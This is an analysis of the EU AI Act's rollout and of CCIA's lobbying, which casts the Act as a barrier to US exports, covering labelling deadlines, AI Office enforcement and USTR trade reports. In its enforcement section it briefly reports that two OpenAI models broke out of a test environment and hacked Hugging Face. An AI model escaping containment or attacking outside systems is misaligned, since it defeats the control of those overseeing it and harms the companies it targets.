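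CCIA Europe's other complaint concerned the labelling rules in Article 50. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, and Article 50(4) requires organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. CCIA Europe had wanted a twelve-month grace period for both and said that developers and deployers would now have "almost no time to comply by 2 August".

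That complaint was too strong for developers with systems already on sale, because the final law gave them four months, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks. Deployers and developers of systems launched after 2 August got no extra time, so the complaint was accurate for them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the deferral does not extend to the other transparency duties.

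| CCIA Europe's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Postpone the GPAI duties | Refused; they applied on 2 August 2025 |
| Postpone duties whose standards are missing | Granted for high-risk systems, until December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Time to remedy good-faith breaches before penalties | For GPAI, the Act already delayed fines until August 2026 |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | Refused |
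| Twelve months' grace for labelling AI content | Four months, for machine-readable marks on systems already on sale |

CCIA Europe also objected that the guidelines and code of practice on labelling would arrive at about the same time as the duties. The same thing had happened with the GPAI rules a year earlier, and it is hard to defend a second time. Despite the timing, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the labelling code by mid-August, according to 高.

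### GPAI enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents from model providers, request access to their models and evaluate them. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, the requests showed that the office expected providers to have spent the preceding year classifying their models, preparing their documentation and either signing the code or finding another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Under the two-year delay that the European companies wanted, none of these duties would have applied until August 2027.

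The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that small has to choose its cases, so heavy-handed enforcement against every model provider is unlikely in the near term.

The AI Office had faced its first test before it had any powers. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 高 reports that the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office may not have been able to act anyway, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times noted in an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

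The Commission toughened its language in September. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No fine appears to have followed so far.

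## The claim that European AI rules are a trade barrier

CCIA also argues in Washington that European technology rules are barriers to American exports. Schruers has made this argument himself, at least about laws other than the AI Act. On 3 September 2025 he signed a statement that CCIA (2025) submitted to the House Judiciary Committee for a hearing on "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation". He wrote that EU rules on digital services cost American companies up to $97.6 billion a year, and that Congress should consider "all available tools and remedies" if Europe kept discriminating.

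Schruers aimed the statement at two EU laws and two similar British ones. The EU laws are the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat their rivals, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services handle content. He did not mention the AI Act in it, and he mentioned AI only once, when he complained that Britain's competition regulator might impose open-ended requirements on AI services. He does not appear to have called the AI Act a trade barrier elsewhere. That claim comes from his colleagues, chiefly Jonathan McHale, and from documents that CCIA issued or co-signed.

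Schruers's attack on the DMA shows the kind of evidence CCIA offers when it tries to prove discrimination. He pointed out that five of the seven companies subject to the DMA's special duties are American, that a sixth has an American parent, and that none has its headquarters in Europe. He also noted that the MEP who was to steer the law through Parliament had said it should focus on the five largest American technology companies.

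### What counts as a trade barrier

A non-tariff barrier is a rule or practice, other than a customs duty, that makes it harder for foreign firms to sell in a market. Some of these rules openly discriminate against foreign firms. France's SecNumCloud, a security certificate for cloud providers, requires a headquarters in the EU and caps foreign ownership at 24%, according to CCIA's *Key Threats to Digital Trade 2025* (2025). On that description, an American-owned provider cannot qualify, no matter how secure its service is.

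Other laws don't mention nationality, but their costs fall mostly on foreign companies. CCIA says this of the DMA, whose thresholds are based on turnover, market value and number of users. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, identical treatment can still count as less favourable to foreign suppliers if it shifts the conditions of competition towards domestic ones, at least in sectors that a member has agreed to open. A higher total cost for foreign companies isn't enough to show such a shift, since they may sell more.

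The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) uses a looser standard for its National Trade Estimate (NTE), an annual report on foreign trade barriers. In its call for comments, USTR (2025) asked commenters to identify significant "barriers to, or distortions of, U.S. exports" and did not require that these be discriminatory. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* objected that the report has for years covered more than explicitly discriminatory policies. The NTE can therefore include a costly safety law that treats everyone alike, so a law's inclusion is weak evidence that it is unfair to Americans.

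### How the claim reached the US government

CCIA (2025) filed comments on 11 March 2025 in a USTR review of unfair foreign trade practices. The next day it joined the US Chamber of Commerce and other lobby groups in a letter to the Trump administration about AI. Stieffatre reports in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations* that the groups called the EU's AI rules "highly prescriptive and overarching" and warned that other countries might copy them. In the passages Stieffatre quotes, the groups complain about the rules' burden and their influence on other countries but do not allege discrimination.

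On 3 July 2025 CCIA and eight other associations sent a second letter, asking President Trump to secure commitments on digital rules in his trade talks with the EU. In the text, published by NFTC (2025), a trade council that also signed, they listed the AI Act with the DMA, the DSA, digital services taxes and the EU's data protection law among rules they called "discriminatory, unreasonable, and burdensome". They gave no example from the AI Act, and their main demands, on regulatory thresholds, fines and overlapping enforcement, fit the DMA better. They also said that the EU's digital agenda was "largely sparing" European competitors. The same day, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and other European companies asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years.

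The talks led to the US–EU Framework Agreement, a joint statement of 21 August 2025. In it, both sides pledged to act on "unjustified digital barriers", in the words of CCIA (2025), and the EU promised not to adopt network usage fees, which would make large websites and streaming services pay telecom operators for traffic. But Brussels Signal (2025) reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU's digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks". Both sides can claim to be right because the pledge covers only "unjustified" barriers, and the EU does not accept that its laws are unjustified.

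Lawyers at Covington still saw uncertainty about how the two sides would carry out the deal (Venkataraman, Stannard and colleagues, *U.S.-EU Trade Framework*, 2026). By the following spring, the United States had signed full trade agreements with nine partners but had only a framework with the EU, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on legislation to remove duties on American goods. USTR welcomed this but said that Brussels also had to address non-tariff barriers (Reuters, *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal*, 2026).

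CCIA made its broadest submission on 30 October 2025, for the next NTE report. CCIA (2025) listed 516 barriers in 61 countries, and McHale complained of "obstacles to the export of the U.S. AI stack". CCIA counted 67 barriers in the EU and its member states, 41 enacted and 26 in development. Twenty concern cloud services and requirements to keep data or infrastructure in a country, twelve concern taxes, and ten concern online content. Only three fall under "Potential Challenges to the Development of AI", where CCIA put the AI Act.

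USTR's report of 31 March 2026 listed the AI Act as a trade barrier, according to *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* (St. Louis, 2026). The 2025 report had also listed it, which NetChoice (2025), another technology lobby group, welcomed. CCIA's October filing therefore didn't put the Act in the report, though it may have helped keep it there. When CCIA (2026) welcomed the new edition, it named five kinds of barrier that USTR had taken up, including digital taxes and forced payments for news, but it didn't name AI rules.

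St. Louis, who directs trade work at Public Citizen, argues that the report repeats corporate demands without enough regard for the public interest. USTR also consults other agencies and American embassies (USTR, 2026), but CCIA itself says industry filings are one of the primary bases for deciding what the report includes.

An entry in the NTE can have consequences even though it is not a legal finding. St. Louis recalls that Trump waved the 2025 edition when he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, which the Supreme Court has since ruled illegal. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which shares CCIA's concerns, told USTR to designate trade barriers formally and pursue them through diplomacy, but advised against retaliatory tariffs because they would hurt American consumers and firms.

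CCIA (2026) submitted its next list on 28 October 2026, for the report due in March 2027.

### What CCIA says is wrong with the Act

In the summary of its October 2025 filing, CCIA says the AI Act creates "substantial compliance burdens and uncertainty for U.S. and global firms", but does not call the Act discriminatory. It objects to late standards, possible double compliance with international standards, disclosure of training data, broad definitions, unclear responsibilities and fines of up to 7% of global turnover. (That ceiling is for banned practices; for model providers it is 3%.) CCIA predicts less AI innovation and investment *in Europe*. These are mostly the arguments that CCIA Europe makes in Brussels, and a European company could make nearly all of them.

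CCIA treats the DMA differently in the same document. It lists the law under "asymmetric platform regulation", says it overwhelmingly targets American firms and calls its burdens discriminatory.

In January 2026 CCIA made a more detailed case against the AI Act in its filing for the Special 301 review, USTR's annual survey of how other countries protect intellectual property. CCIA (2026) announced that the main addition that year was a section on AI rules. There, CCIA argued that the public summary of training data threatens trade secrets, that the Act extends EU copyright law beyond its original scope, and that the code of practice goes even further.

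The trade-secret argument is overstated. CCIA first quotes the Act correctly as requiring a "sufficiently detailed" summary, but later says it requires a "comprehensive" one, which may be incompatible with secrecy. That word comes from Recital 107, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". CCIA also warns that mandatory disclosure would give foreign competitors insight into American companies' methods. But Mistral and every other provider on the EU market must publish the same kind of summary, so American companies get the same insight into their rivals.

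CCIA has a stronger argument on copyright. Under Recital 106, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should follow EU copyright rules "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place. If an American developer trains a model at home on works it may lawfully use there under fair use, it would still have to respect rights holders' opt-outs under EU law to sell that model in Europe. It cannot easily produce a second version for Europe, because removing works after training usually means training again. EU rules would then affect how companies work inside the United States, which is a real source of trade friction.

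The recital's stated reason also concerns fair competition: no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards. A developer that trains its models in Paris has to follow EU copyright law anyway, so without some rule of this kind, the law would favour its American competitor. Because the wording appears only in a recital, it is uncertain how far the duty in Article 53 applies abroad.

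CCIA asked USTR only to monitor the EU closely, not to put it on a watch list. USTR went further in its report of 30 April 2026, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report* (2026) summarises. It added the EU to its watch list for intellectual property barriers, according to MLex's *EU added to USTR Special 301 watch list over IP policy concerns*. USTR's review covers all intellectual property, from medicines to piracy, so the listing is weak evidence that CCIA's argument about AI persuaded anyone.

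### Whether the Act restricts American exports

Overall, CCIA argues that the AI Act restricts American trade by making it more expensive to sell in Europe. CCIA says American technology companies depend on foreign sales and bear most of that expense because they lead in AI.

The premise about foreign sales is sound. In a statement to a House trade subcommittee on 9 January 2026, McHale said that CCIA's members typically earn over half their revenue abroad and that companies need large markets to recover what they invest in AI (CCIA, 2026). CCIA also says the United States exported about $200 billion of digitally enabled services to the euro area in 2024, with a surplus of $107.6 billion. These totals cover far more than AI, including financial and consulting services delivered online. McHale named the DMA in the letter but not the AI Act, and the annex's examples of threatening rules on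 AI training came from Brazil, Australia, Canada, Korea and the United Kingdom.

The Act raises costs, but CCIA does not quantify them in its filings. The law firm King & Spalding says the Act's burdens "remain untested".

Whether those costs fall mainly on Americans depends on the part of the Act. Most developers with models above the computing threshold are American, so American companies will probably bear most of the cost of Article 55. In its Special 301 filing, CCIA calls such thresholds an inaccurate measure of risk. That criticism is fair, but a threshold can be inaccurate without being biased, and this one counts calculations wherever the developer is based. Mistral and Chinese developers that sell in Europe have the same duties if their models exceed it. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for these models in 2023, and they would have had less reason to do so if they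 had expected the costs to fall only on Americans.

The high-risk rules, by contrast, affect manufacturers, banks and employers all over Europe. Fixed compliance costs are also a greater burden for a small developer than for Google. CCIA makes a similar point when it warns that competing technical standards for opting out of AI training would "disadvantage smaller developers".

Enforcement could be biased against American companies even if the Act's text is not. The two developers that the Commission is known to have questioned about safety incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. But it questioned them about specific incidents, and enforcement has lasted only a few months, which is too short to show a pattern.

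The EU usually replies that its rules apply equally. Its antitrust chief told the Financial Times in August 2025 that American technology companies are subject to the same laws as any other player, wherever they have their headquarters. Schruers quoted and rejected this claim in his statement to Congress. For the DMA, he had the list of designated companies and the politicians' own words to support him. CCIA's filings contain no comparable evidence about the AI Act, so the EU's reply is much stronger for the AI Act than for the DMA.

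Even if the costs fell mostly on American companies, CCIA would still have to show that they reduce trade, for instance because a company keeps a product out of Europe or loses customers to a local rival. Its filings cite no such case for the AI Act. Apple did hold back its new AI features in Europe in 2024, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act.

ITIF (2026), an American think tank that wants Washington to respond to the DMA, offers a reasonable test. It argues that regulation is legitimate when it is neutral, proportionate and based on evidence and sound economics, and becomes a trade problem when it "functions as a discriminatory tool". The AI Act's duties for model providers look neutral. They may not be proportionate, but a law can burden all companies too heavily without protecting any of them from competition.

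### The $2.2 trillion estimate

CCIA's largest estimate of the harm done by EU rules is that the "broad range of EU digital regulation" could cost US firms up to $2.2 trillion by 2030. The figure appears in *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers and the US-EU Framework*, which CCIA issued on 21 November 2025, ahead of a visit by American trade officials to Brussels. The paper does not explain the method or break the total down by law, and refers readers to a factsheet from March 2025.

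The estimate is hard to reconcile with the one Schruers had given Congress two months earlier. At $97.6 billion a year, costs from 2025 to 2030 would total about $586 billion, and it would take more than 22 years to reach $2.2 trillion. Both figures are upper limits, so the larger one must reflect very rapid growth in costs, a longer period or losses not counted in the smaller one.

Direct compliance costs make up very little of the annual figure. Schruers put them at $2.2 billion a year, about 2% of his total, including roughly $1 billion for the DMA and $750 million for the DSA. That leaves about $450 million a year for every other EU digital law in the estimate, including the AI Act if CCIA counted it at all. The research dates from July 2025, before the duties for model providers began, so it could not have measured what those duties cost in practice. Neither the annual figure nor the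 $2.2 trillion is a usable estimate of what the AI Act costs American companies.

The November paper also shows which issues CCIA most wanted Washington to press. It has sections on platform regulation, telecoms rules, digital taxes, satellites, and cloud services and public procurement, but none on the AI Act. It mentions AI mainly to ask that the EU not extend DMA-style designations to it. The list of outstanding issues CCIA published with the paper also omits the Act. The Commission had proposed the AI omnibus two days earlier, so CCIA may have expected relief to come from Brussels. But if CCIA had considered the Act a leading barrier to American exports, it would probably have included it.

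### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The paper does cover another law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026. CCIA had objected to it before there was a text. In October 2025 it predicted "a European-only cloud infrastructure for public services and critical sectors" that would effectively exclude American providers. A month later it expected requirements that would favour EU providers "solely based on their country of establishment".

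A law with such a requirement would explicitly discriminate by where a company is based. Amazon or Google could meet every technical standard and still lose a public contract, whereas under the AI Act either can sell a model in Europe if it meets the Act's duties. Since the EU could not say that its rules apply equally, it would have to argue that dependence on foreign suppliers is itself a security risk, for example because American law can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad. CCIA says that excluding American cloud providers would conflict with the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, although that agreement has exceptions for security.

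The two laws could become harder to separate over time. King & Spalding warns that when official EU documents treat foreign technology as a risk in itself, the duties on foreign providers tend to expand.
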